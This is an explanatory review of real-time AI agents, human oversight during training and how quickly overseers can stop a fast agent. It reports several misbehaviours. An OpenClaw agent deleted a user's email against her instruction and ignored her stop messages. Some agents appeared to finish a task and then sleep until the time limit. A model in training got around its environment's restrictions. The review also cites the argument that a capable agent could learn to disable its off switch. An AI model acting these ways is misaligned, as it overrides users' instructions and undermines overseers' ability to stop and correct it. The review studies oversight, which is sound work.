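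One of their experiments complicates the case against training in an environment that waits for the agent. Reinforcement learning in the waiting version of the game raised Gemma 4 E4B's score there from 0.06 to 0.17. Much of the gain carried over to real time, where the score rose from zero to 0.14 with 250-millisecond steps and from zero to 0.08 with 40-millisecond steps. This is probably because training hardly changed the model's median response time, which went from 62 to 68 milliseconds. Schneider and colleagues' model, by contrast, was free to reason at length. Training in a waiting environment probably does the most harm when it can lengthen the policy's response time.

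### Thinking and acting in parallel

An agent can also act on one line of thought while continuing another. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, proposed AgileThinker, which runs two models side by side:

1. A planning model reasons without interruption, over as many game steps as it needs.
2. Near the end of each step, a faster model reads the latest game state and whatever the planner has written so far.
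3. The faster model picks an action before the step ends.

The fast model can act on an unfinished plan. In Snake, for example, half a page of reasoning may already show that the nearest apple is in a dead end.

Wen and colleagues tested AgileThinker, which combines DeepSeek's R1 as the planner with V3 as the fast model, on a road-crossing game, Snake and the cooking game Overcooked. When they cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planner's score on its own fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. When they made the games harder, the fast model's score on its own fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. AgileThinker needs some tuning, because the fast model did best with about 5,000 tokens per step in the road-crossing game and about 2,000 in the other two.

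Schneider and colleagues got much worse results from the same design. When they built AgileThinker from their waiting-world agent, it earned an average of 18 per cent of the reward on held-out tasks, the same as that agent alone. But their intervals were at least ten times shorter and their model was far smaller, so a plan had little time to become useful.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, September 2026) describes AsyncLLM, which runs several streams of text in a single model. Each stream can read what the others are writing, without any extra training. One stream can process incoming video while a second reasons about it and a third chooses actions.

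The difficulty is that a model normally has to process text again when that text moves to a new place in its input. For every earlier token, the model stores a vector called a key, k. It compares the keys with a query, q, from the token it is working on. Many models mark position by rotating these vectors, with a rotation ρ that depends on the position. If the query is at position i and the key at position j, the comparison depends only on the distance between them:

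⟨ρ(q, i), ρ(k, j)⟩ = ⟨ρ(q, i − j), k⟩.

AsyncLLM can therefore rotate only the new query and leave thousands of stored keys unchanged. Each stream can arrange the other streams' text in its own order and read new tokens as soon as they appear.

Yakushev and colleagues tested this on 34 tasks in which an agent reads a live computer log and looks for faults such as a memory leak. With a Qwen 3.6 model, an ordinary agent that read the whole log before answering got 21 right. The asynchronous agent got 19 right after reading, on average, 55 per cent of the log. An ordinary agent that could answer early got 16 right after 59 per cent. Differences of two or three tasks could be chance, but the saving in time is substantial. In the shooting game Doom, the asynchronous agent reacted much faster than an ordinary one and kept the benefit of reasoning.

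Running several streams doesn't teach a model how much to think. Before Yakushev and colleagues told the Qwen 3.6 model to consider only resource problems and keep its reasoning short, it thought at length about unrelated issues, fell behind the log and had an accuracy below 10 per cent. They also warn that a fast stream may carry out a harmful action before a slower checking stream can intervene.

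### Models' sense of elapsed time

A model could more easily decide whether to keep thinking if it could tell how long its thinking takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains why it usually can't. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, 8 through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The model's input doesn't include which of these speeds applies or how many seconds have passed since the model began.

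Garikaparthi asked models to predict how long they would need for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too high and GPT-4o's nearly four times, perhaps because the models had learned how long such tasks take people. GPT-5 also judged which task was slower in 11 pairs where the one labelled harder was quicker for it, and was right about only two. GPT-4o also misjudged tasks it had already finished, reporting 30 seconds for multi-step tasks that had taken ten minutes.

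Newer agents do better, mainly because they can check a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told three agents to work for a set time on each of 222 tasks, including programming, research and office work. Each agent attempted each task three times, with a different time limit each time. The limits ranged from about a minute to 60 hours.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
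|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times too long or short | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, whatever the instruction said. The difference between Fable and Astra comes mainly from the models, since swapping the software around them changed the results much less than swapping the models did. An agent could also keep time well without doing useful work. In 14 of 158 reviewed Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up.

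Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the agents afterwards how long a run had taken. Removing timestamps and other time cues from the record increased the typical error fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. The agents therefore rely heavily on such cues to estimate elapsed time.

Checking a clock works well for a task that lasts an hour. It is less useful in Frogger, because the check itself takes tokens and the next car may arrive before it is finished. Models can respond to urgency without a clock if they are told about it. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that models gave shorter answers, without loss of quality, when users said they were in a hurry. In Frogger, nobody tells the agent how long it has, so it has to learn from experience how much reasoning it can do before the next car arrives.

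### Faster models and tasks that wait

Models and chips keep getting faster, but in Frogger's held-out task, special training helped more than an eightfold increase in speed. Under a token clock, generating text eight times as fast has the same effect as allowing 400 tokens per update instead of 50. That change raised the waiting-world agent's wins from 0 to 49 per cent. Schneider and colleagues' training raised them to 69 per cent with no increase in speed.

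The results from the shooting game support the objection more strongly. The two mid-sized local models answered in 200 to 300 milliseconds and kept more than 80 per cent of their single-agent score when the game advanced every 250 milliseconds. But the smallest models were faster and scored almost nothing, so speed helps only if the model can play the game. Developers can also use extra speed to let a model reason for longer, and training in an environment that waits for the model rewards longer reasoning.

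Faster chips don't remove delays outside the model. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) simulates users who keep acting while an assistant writes its advice. The measured response time for Claude Opus 5.5 includes network delay and time in the provider's queue.

The other common objection is that most office and coding work does wait for the agent. This is largely true, and Schneider and colleagues agree that environments that wait suit coding and most computer use. A bug stays the same while an agent thinks about it. Ten more minutes of reasoning cost money and try the user's patience, but they don't make the repair wrong.

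The objection is weaker when other people can change the same page or calendar while the agent reasons, and it fails when the task is to watch for something, such as a fault in a log or a reply that never comes. None of these studies measured how much of agents' everyday work involves shared pages and calendars or watching for events. For now, the case for real-time training is strong for games, monitoring, live assistance and robots, and weak for ordinary programming.

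The evidence for the training method is also narrow. It comes from one small model playing two grid games with a few possible moves and perfectly regular updates. Starting slowly and then increasing the time pressure requires control over the environment's speed, so that part of the training has to happen in simulation.

A token clock is also a simplification, because it counts the tokens a model writes but not the time spent reading new observations, running tools or waiting for a server. Wen and colleagues checked their token clock against real time on DeepSeek's online service and found that time increased almost perfectly linearly with token count, at about 0.047 seconds per token. AgileThinker also beat both of its component models in all three games when they ran on a real clock. But each game step in that test lasted six minutes, long enough to hide most fixed delays. At the same speed,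 a step of 50 tokens would last about 2.4 seconds, and one slow network response could use all of it. Developers should therefore prepare an agent trained on a token clock as they would a robot, by measuring its full latency where it will run and varying the interval in training to match.

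## Human overseers during training

Training builds in the assumption that the overseer always responds in time because no person can keep up with a simulator. An agent learning an Atari game may need 100 million frames, which would take about 19 days to watch without a break at the console's 60 frames per second. Parallel simulation is even harder to keep up with, since a person can follow only one or two robots and Mishra and colleagues trained their walking policy on thousands of simulated ones at once.

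Developers either have a program do the overseeing, which takes no simulated time, or slow the simulation until a person can keep up.

### Slowing the game down

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, did both in turn. They wanted an agent to learn a game without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one that the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't achieve this, because it finds out that an action is bad by trying it. Their procedure had three stages:

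1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. The agent proposed an action at each step. If the action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. With the game paused, the researchers trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. They set it to block too often rather than too rarely.
3. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

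Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

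In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the easy first level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and an earlier Blocker failed to detect the danger in that unusual position. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

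The Blocker also has to stay on permanently. A fully trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action. They conclude that the agent kept forgetting how bad catastrophes were.

### What the watching costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the total labour time by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. For Pong, that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. At the game's normal speed, those 20,000 observations would last 6 minutes if each covers one frame, or 22 minutes if each covers four.

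The human time required rises as the agent improves, because attempted catastrophes become rare. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms. The paper estimates that overseeing this would take a year or more, and concludes that its method would not scale even to other Atari games.

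It also states that the method can't be used for real-world tasks that are intrinsically fast. A falling robot can't be slowed to a tenth of its normal speed the way a game can. Even where developers control the speed, slowing the environment may make learning take too long.

Blocking an action at the last moment could prevent all three forbidden outcomes. It often can't prevent the loss of a point in Pong, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, extended the method to such cases. Before each action, their program uses a learned model of the world to simulate the policy several steps ahead, and a Blocker checks the predicted states. If one looks dangerous, a planner replaces the current action. They report fewer catastrophes than with earlier methods on simulated control tasks. Looking ahead might also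 make up for a slow overseer, since a warning ten steps early leaves ten steps to react, but they did not test this.

### Matching late feedback to earlier actions

People can also train an agent with praise and criticism, which arrive after the action they refer to. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. To allow for the person's delay, TAMER divides the credit for each signal among several recent actions.

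The division depends on an assumed probability distribution f for the delay. If an action lasted from time tₛ to tₑ and the feedback came at time t, the action's weight is the probability that the delay lies between t − tₑ and t − tₛ:

w = ∫ f(τ) dτ, from τ = t − tₑ to τ = t − tₛ.

In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues assume that human feedback is equally likely to arrive at any time from 0.2 to 4 seconds after the behavior it refers to. With 15 minutes of feedback, their agent learned to play Atari's Bowling better than people do. Following a suggestion by Knox and Stone, *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) models the delay with a gamma distribution with parameters 2.0 and 0.28. If the second number is a scale in seconds, the most likely delay is 0.28 seconds and the average is 0.56.

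COACH, a method from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), uses a single fixed delay and assigns all the credit to whatever the agent was doing that long ago. The right delay varies from task to task. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the original COACH worked with a delay of 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds, while the 2019 paper's own agent needed a delay of one step, or just over a second.

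Suppose a robot chooses a new action every half second, and one of its actions knocks over a cup. That action ends, the next one runs its full half second, and only then does the trainer press "bad". The methods divide the blame as follows:

| When the action ran | TAMER, gamma delay | Deep TAMER | COACH, 0.2 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s before the press | 0.53 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 s (knocks over the cup) | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0 |
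| 1 to 1.5 s | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 2 s | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 s, each of four actions | under 0.01 | 0.13 | 0 |

COACH assigns all of the negative feedback to the wrong action. The other two methods spread it over the right action and others that weren't responsible, and need more feedback before the errors average out. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (2017), people responded to a robot's movements after about 0.66 seconds, so the press in this example would come at a typical time.

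Ignoring the delay in human feedback can make the feedback useless. In a maze experiment in *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding human feedback directly to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but when it came late, the agent did no better than one without any feedback.

Overseers' reaction delays are in real seconds, so a faster simulation fits more actions into each delay and makes it harder to tell which one the overseer was responding to. At ten times real time, Deep TAMER's window covers 76 of the robot's half-second actions, and each gets about 1 per cent of the blame.

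### Learning from interruptions

Interrupting an agent can teach it something the overseer didn't intend. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If fetching earns 1 point, sorting earns 0.6, interrupted trips earn nothing, and it rains half the time, going outside averages 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable agent might learn to disable the switch.

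Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state s′. It uses the best action even if the overseer forces a different one, so forced actions don't lower the estimate. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually comes next, so interruptions do bias it. Orseau and Armstrong remove the bias by substituting the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen.

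The proofs require the agent to get enough uninterrupted experience. The overseer can therefore interrupt more often as training goes on, but cannot interrupt every time from the start.

In this model, the overseer's decision at each step can depend on everything that has happened so far, and it replaces the agent's action at that same step, with no delay for reaction time. The result for Q-learning should still hold if interruptions come late, because Q-learning can learn from actions that somebody else chose, whatever the reason. But the result covers only what the agent learns from interruptions, and an agent that is indifferent to the off switch can still do damage before anybody reaches it.

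Saunders and colleagues wanted the opposite effect. Their penalty is meant to teach the agent to avoid whatever the overseer blocks, which works if the block arrives in time. A late block would penalize a later and possibly harmless action, as in the cup example.

### When people actually step in

Much research on learning from corrections uses a simulated overseer, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. A common version steps in as soon as the robot's action is clearly worse than an expert's.

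Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, compared this assumption with the behaviour of eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in, but people tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress or had lost progress for a while.

The researchers then built a simulated overseer that intervenes when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold. On new data, it predicted 61 per cent of real interventions, while the overseer that reacts to bad actions predicted 45 per cent. The model is still rough, as only 18 per cent of the interventions it predicted took place, compared with 11 per cent for the other.

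The choice of overseer changed which learning method looked best. With four real people supervising, the ranking of six methods exactly matched the ranking under the simulated progress-based overseer, but not the ranking under the simulated overseer that reacts to bad actions. This shows that an unrealistic overseer can mislead researchers, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of reaction time, because the two simulated overseers also respond to different things.

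### Letting a program choose the moment

In 2026, several groups tried to automate the operator's job in training real robots. In the usual method, HIL-SERL, a person watches the robot throughout and takes the controls when it gets stuck or is in danger. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list fatigue and inconsistent response times among the drawbacks of this method. Their system, AutoSERL, uses fixed rules based on one recorded demonstration. It guides the arm back when it strays more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the recorded path, and replays part of the demonstration if the arm makes no progress for 20 steps. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached a 100 per cent success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL.

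*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with a second learning agent. This agent chooses among three ways to control the arm: the policy in training, a correction that steers the arm back towards a demonstration, and a program of scripted movements. Its choice runs for a while before it chooses again. The agent learns from the task reward, minus a penalty for using help. It also has to let the policy work alone from time to time, because otherwise it might keep using help after the policy no longer needs it.

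They tested the system on five tasks with a real arm:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene (earlier version) | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

People and programs controlled the robot for a combined 56 per cent of training steps, nearly all of them controlled by programs. In a ring-moving task, as the policy improved, its share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent.

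People still handled safety overrides, and most of their remaining interventions came early in training, when the untrained policy might do something dangerous. The program therefore took over the decisions that can wait a second or two, leaving people to handle emergencies, where reaction time matters most.

### From an instant overseer to a slow one

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether a policy trained under an overseer that responds instantly behaves differently under a slow one, so any answer has to be inferred from related results.

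The closest experiment is by Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They trained a simulated humanoid to imitate an expert program that took over when the humanoid's accumulated errors reached a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later intervention. With equal amounts of data, the average reward was 4,165 when the expert intervened early, 3,714 at a medium delay and 3,343 when it intervened late. Zhu et al. explain the drop with the example of a car that drifts off the road. If the expert brakes just before the car hits a tree, the policy learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the road.

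They also found a partial remedy. After each intervention in a driving simulation, they asked the human expert to rate how late it had been from 1 to 4. They used the ratings to estimate which earlier actions had led to the intervention. On a simulated highway, this cut the share of drives that ended in a crash or off the road from 85 to 34 per cent.

These results show that late corrections make worse training data, but not what happens when the overseer's speed changes after training. They also measure delay by accumulated error rather than in seconds.

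In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) varied the overseer's delay while keeping the agent the same. Their overseer is a shield, a program that replaces any action that could lead to an accident. In one test, a robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child. With up-to-date observations, the shield intervened 91 times in 2,000 steps and the robot collected 42.5 treasures. With observations three steps old, the shield intervened 122 times and the robot collected 26.8. The shield had to intervene sooner because it allowed for the worst the child could have done since the last observation. However, the robot followed a fixed program, so it had never learned to rely on a faster shield.

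The reason to expect a difference is that an instant overseer can prevent crashes that a human would be too slow to stop. Suppose a cart drives at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 centimetres to stop. An instant overseer can wait until the cart is 25 centimetres from a wall. If the policy learns to turn at 30 centimetres, it earns full reward, and on the rare occasions it fails to turn, the overseer stops the cart in time. A person who takes half a second to react must start reacting at 75 centimetres. If that person waits to see whether the cart turns at 30 centimetres and it doesn't, the cart hits the wall at full speed.

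A penalty for each intervention would only teach the policy to stay outside the 25-centimetre line. The Pong agent still made occasional attempts despite its penalties, which suggests that such failures would continue. Saunders and colleagues also tested agents whose overseer stopped blocking altogether after the first phase. These agents still received penalties but kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games.

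The effect could be small if the person knows the delay and steps in early, as the shield does. The policy would then lose reward to needless interventions, but it wouldn't crash. Training under a slow overseer could also teach the policy to act quickly, because harmful actions that end before the overseer reacts may go unpunished.

Researchers could easily run the missing experiment in simulation. They could delay each of the overseer's blocks by 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 second, train several policies at each delay, and test every policy at all four delays. D'Ambrosio and colleagues used a similar design in their tests with the table-tennis robot, varying the simulated latency in training.

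## Stopping an agent that acts faster than its overseer

Saunders and colleagues could slow an Atari game down until a person kept up with it. An agent at work usually runs at its own speed, and keeps acting while its overseer tries to stop it. The time from the start of a harmful action to the moment a stop takes effect is the stop latency. It has five parts:

1. Noticing: the overseer sees that something is wrong, or an alarm goes off.
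2. Deciding: the overseer works out whether to stop the agent.
3. Sending: the overseer presses a button, types a message or walks to the machine.
4. Receiving: the command travels to the agent, or to the system that runs it, and waits until a program reads it.
5. Ceasing: the actions already under way finish or break off. A robot arm, for example, needs time to brake.

Published figures often leave some of these out. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company's system for stopping models on its research computers halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time taken to notice a problem and decide to intervene, which can be much longer.

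If an agent completes r actions per second and the stop latency is L seconds, the number of actions it completes before it stops is

N = r × L.

Suppose an agent updates a shop's customer records at two actions per second, and it has misread a rule, so every action is wrong. Out of every 50 actions, 49 change a record, which the shop can restore from a backup, and one sends a customer an email, which nobody can take back.

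| Part | Time | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 40 s | 80 |
| Deciding | 10 s | 20 |
| Sending | 5 s | 10 |
| Receiving | 3 s | 6 |
| Ceasing | 2 s | 4 |
| Total | 60 s | 120 |

The shop has to restore about 118 records, and two or three customers get a wrong email. Halving the stop latency would halve the repair work, but it would reduce the chance of sending any wrong emails by less. If a fraction p of actions is irreversible and these actions occur at random, the chance of at least one among the N actions before the stop is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. That is 91 per cent for 120 actions and 70 per cent for 60. To get it below 10 per cent, the overseer would have to stop the agent within five actions, or 2.5 seconds, but noticing the problem alone takes 40 seconds.

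The number of actions an agent completes before it is stopped depends only on its action rate multiplied by the overseer's latency, so slowing the agent with a rate limit helps as much as speeding up the overseer by the same factor. At one action every ten seconds, the same agent would complete six actions in the minute, with an 11 per cent chance of a wrong email.

Reversible actions don't always stay reversible, either. The shop can correct a wrong price, but by then a customer may have bought something at that price.

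### A button, a robot arm and an egg

The receiving stage can be slow even when the agent and the button are in the same room. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm move towards an egg at constant speed. A person had to press a button to stop the arm as close to the egg as possible without touching it.

The button did not cut the power. It changed the state that the agent observed from "Normal" to "Emergency", and the agent had learned from earlier attempts to stop in an emergency. It used the Sarsa algorithm, whose standard loop has four steps:

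1. Take the chosen action.
2. Observe the reward and the new state.
3. Choose the next action.
4. Learn from what has just happened, then return to step 1.

With this loop, an agent that observes the emergency chooses to stop, but finishes a learning update before it sends the stop command to the motor. In Travnik and colleagues' "reactive" version, the agent acts as soon as it has chosen an action and learns afterwards. Mahmood and colleagues also recommend this order for robots.

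To imitate an agent with more to learn at every step, the researchers added 50 milliseconds to each update. Learning then takes up most of each cycle, so a button press usually comes during an update, and the agent observes it 25 milliseconds later on average. The reactive agent acts at that point, while the standard agent runs another 50-millisecond update first and acts about 75 milliseconds after the press. An arm moving at 1 metre per second would travel 5 centimetres during the extra 50 milliseconds.

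Four people took part, with 80 attempts for each loop, and didn't know which loop was running. The standard loop had more than four times as many failed stops as the reactive loop. The reactive loop had about as many as a hard-wired stop, but that comparison is rough because the hard-wired attempts were the participants' practice rounds.

Four people is a small sample, but the recorded times support the explanation. After the button press, the standard agent took roughly the length of a learning update to stop, while the reactive agent's delay was negligible. The experiment may exaggerate how much the order of steps in the loop matters in everyday use. Participants had practised with a fast stop and then used the two loops in random order, so they couldn't learn to press earlier for the slow one.

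The difference disappears when the environment pauses until the agent acts, as Travnik and colleagues confirmed on a simple navigation task. A developer who tested the stop button only in a simulator that pauses this way would have no reason to prefer either loop.

### The OpenClaw inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to.

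Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile, the agent kept running commands to move old messages to the trash. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut it down there.

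Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that it attempted to delete emails. One command in the screenshot applied to every email from before 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Email services usually let people recover messages from the trash for a few weeks, so much of the damage was probably reversible.

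The deletions started because an instruction was lost, not because the agent was fast. When the record of an agent's work grows too long for the model's input, software replaces it with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Yue said that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she added this inbox. A summary that kept the job but left out her instruction to wait may therefore have looked like permission to continue.

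Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that the agent later told Yue it remembered her instruction. The agent's answer isn't strong evidence against her explanation, because her question had just mentioned the instruction.

The deletions continued because her messages didn't work as stop commands, most likely because the agent had not read them. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), from early January, describes a default in which the program held any message sent during a run until the run ended, then gave the agent all the waiting messages together. A few set phrases could stop a run at once, but Yue's were apparently not among them. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to these phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her messages. This explanation is likely but not certain,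 because it depends on which version and settings she had.

The number of messages the agent trashed depended on how soon it was stopped. Yue was suspicious by 6:00 and had decided to intervene by 6:01. She spent the next two minutes sending commands that had no effect, and then had to run to the machine. A working stop command would have saved her the run and at least two minutes, whereas reacting faster would have saved less than a minute.

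The current version of OpenClaw passes other messages to the agent during a run, but only when the model is about to make its next decision. According to OpenClaw's documentation, tools already running finish first, and a single command can do a lot of damage in that time. One comment in Yue's screenshot was an instruction to keep looping until everything old was cleared. If the loop runs inside one command, an ordinary message such as "leave the invoices alone" reaches the model only after the loop has ended.

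Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". She had come to trust the procedure after it worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test couldn't show her that the instruction might get lost. The agent also waited for her approval before acting there, so she presumably never had to stop it in a hurry. The test couldn't show her how long a stop would take, just as a simulator that pauses for the overseer can't.

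### Taking over a moving car

The best measurements of how quickly people step in come from research on automated cars. In some of these cars, drivers may read or watch a film until an alarm sounds and they must take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from the alarm, or from the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

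The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 108 kilometres per hour travels about 82 metres. Averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Comparisons within studies show what makes the difference:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time available, against short | +1.35 s |
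| Holding a device, against not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, against first | −1.00 s |
| Alarm with sound, against a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each.

Drivers would probably take longer to respond in a first real emergency than the overall average. Many participants took over several times, and practice shortens the response by about a second. The studies also left out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues add that crashes depend on the slowest responses, and an average is a poor guide to how a driver who has fallen asleep will respond.

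Drivers in real cars can be faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Some of the difference may come from who was driving, since a test driver watching the road can react sooner than someone watching a film.

Many studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first input, usually defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. A driver can do either without having looked at the next lane, so a quick takeover can still be a bad one. Before acting, the driver has to notice the alarm, make sense of the traffic, choose a response and move hands and feet into position. Drivers with more time also check the mirrors and adjust their posture. In an emergency, drivers may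 swerve or brake hard before they understand the situation, which Liang and colleagues call "rush control".

According to an earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, which is more than twice the average takeover time. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The quick reactions may not have caused the crashes, since emergencies make both more likely. But takeover time alone is clearly a poor measure of safety.

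Liang and colleagues propose looking at the takeover buffer, the time available minus the takeover time. If the warning comes 7 seconds ahead and the driver takes over after 2.7 seconds, the buffer is 4.3 seconds. If the buffer is negative, the car reaches the limit of what it can handle before the driver has control. Much earlier warnings add little safety, and drivers may dismiss them as false alarms.

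Pressing stop on a software agent takes less skill than steering a car, but the earlier stages can be harder for the overseer. An alarm alerts a driver, whereas Yue had to spot the deletions herself. An overseer may also need to understand the task before stopping the agent. Halting it halfway through moving a database, for example, could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one.

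### Is a person in the loop a safeguard?

Many agents are slow enough for a person to stop. The computer-use agents that Xu tested took an average of 6.5 seconds from screenshot to action, more than twice the average driver's takeover time. An attentive person with a working stop button could often halt such an agent within an action or two.

People can also begin to stop an agent before it does any harm. In Travnik and colleagues' experiment, participants watched the arm approach and pressed the button before it reached the egg. If a person can recognise the danger T seconds before the damage, a stop works whenever the total time to decide, send the signal, receive it and halt the agent is less than T. Foresight can therefore make up for slow reactions, which is the strongest argument for human oversight of fast machines.

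A person is also a useful backup when an automatic stop fails. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which a model in training got around the restrictions on its environment. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and somebody had to stop the run by hand.

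But that manual stop came two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, so the incident is also strong evidence against relying on people for speed. At two actions per second, as in the shop example, an agent would complete about 2,000 actions in the 18 minutes before the acknowledgement and about 20,000 before the manual stop. A system that halts output 35 seconds after a decision would remove most of the delay after the acknowledgement, but none of the 18 minutes before it.

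An overseer can't anticipate a harmful action that gives no warning. A wrong email looks like any other until somebody reads it, and the agent sends it in a fraction of a second. No training or better alarm will make a person fast enough to stop the email once the agent starts sending it.

People also stop watching. Much of the appeal of agents such as OpenClaw is that they work overnight, when the stop latency can last until the user wakes up. At one action every ten seconds, an agent completes 2,880 actions in eight hours. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that he would let an agent scan messages or track news while he slept, but was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback. This division is sensible because a bad reply to a customer may do its damage before morning, while a bad news summary does little harm in that time.

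A person in the loop is therefore a safeguard when the harm is slow, visible in advance or easy to undo, provided that the stop command works and somebody is watching. A person who can only react cannot protect against fast, irreversible actions.

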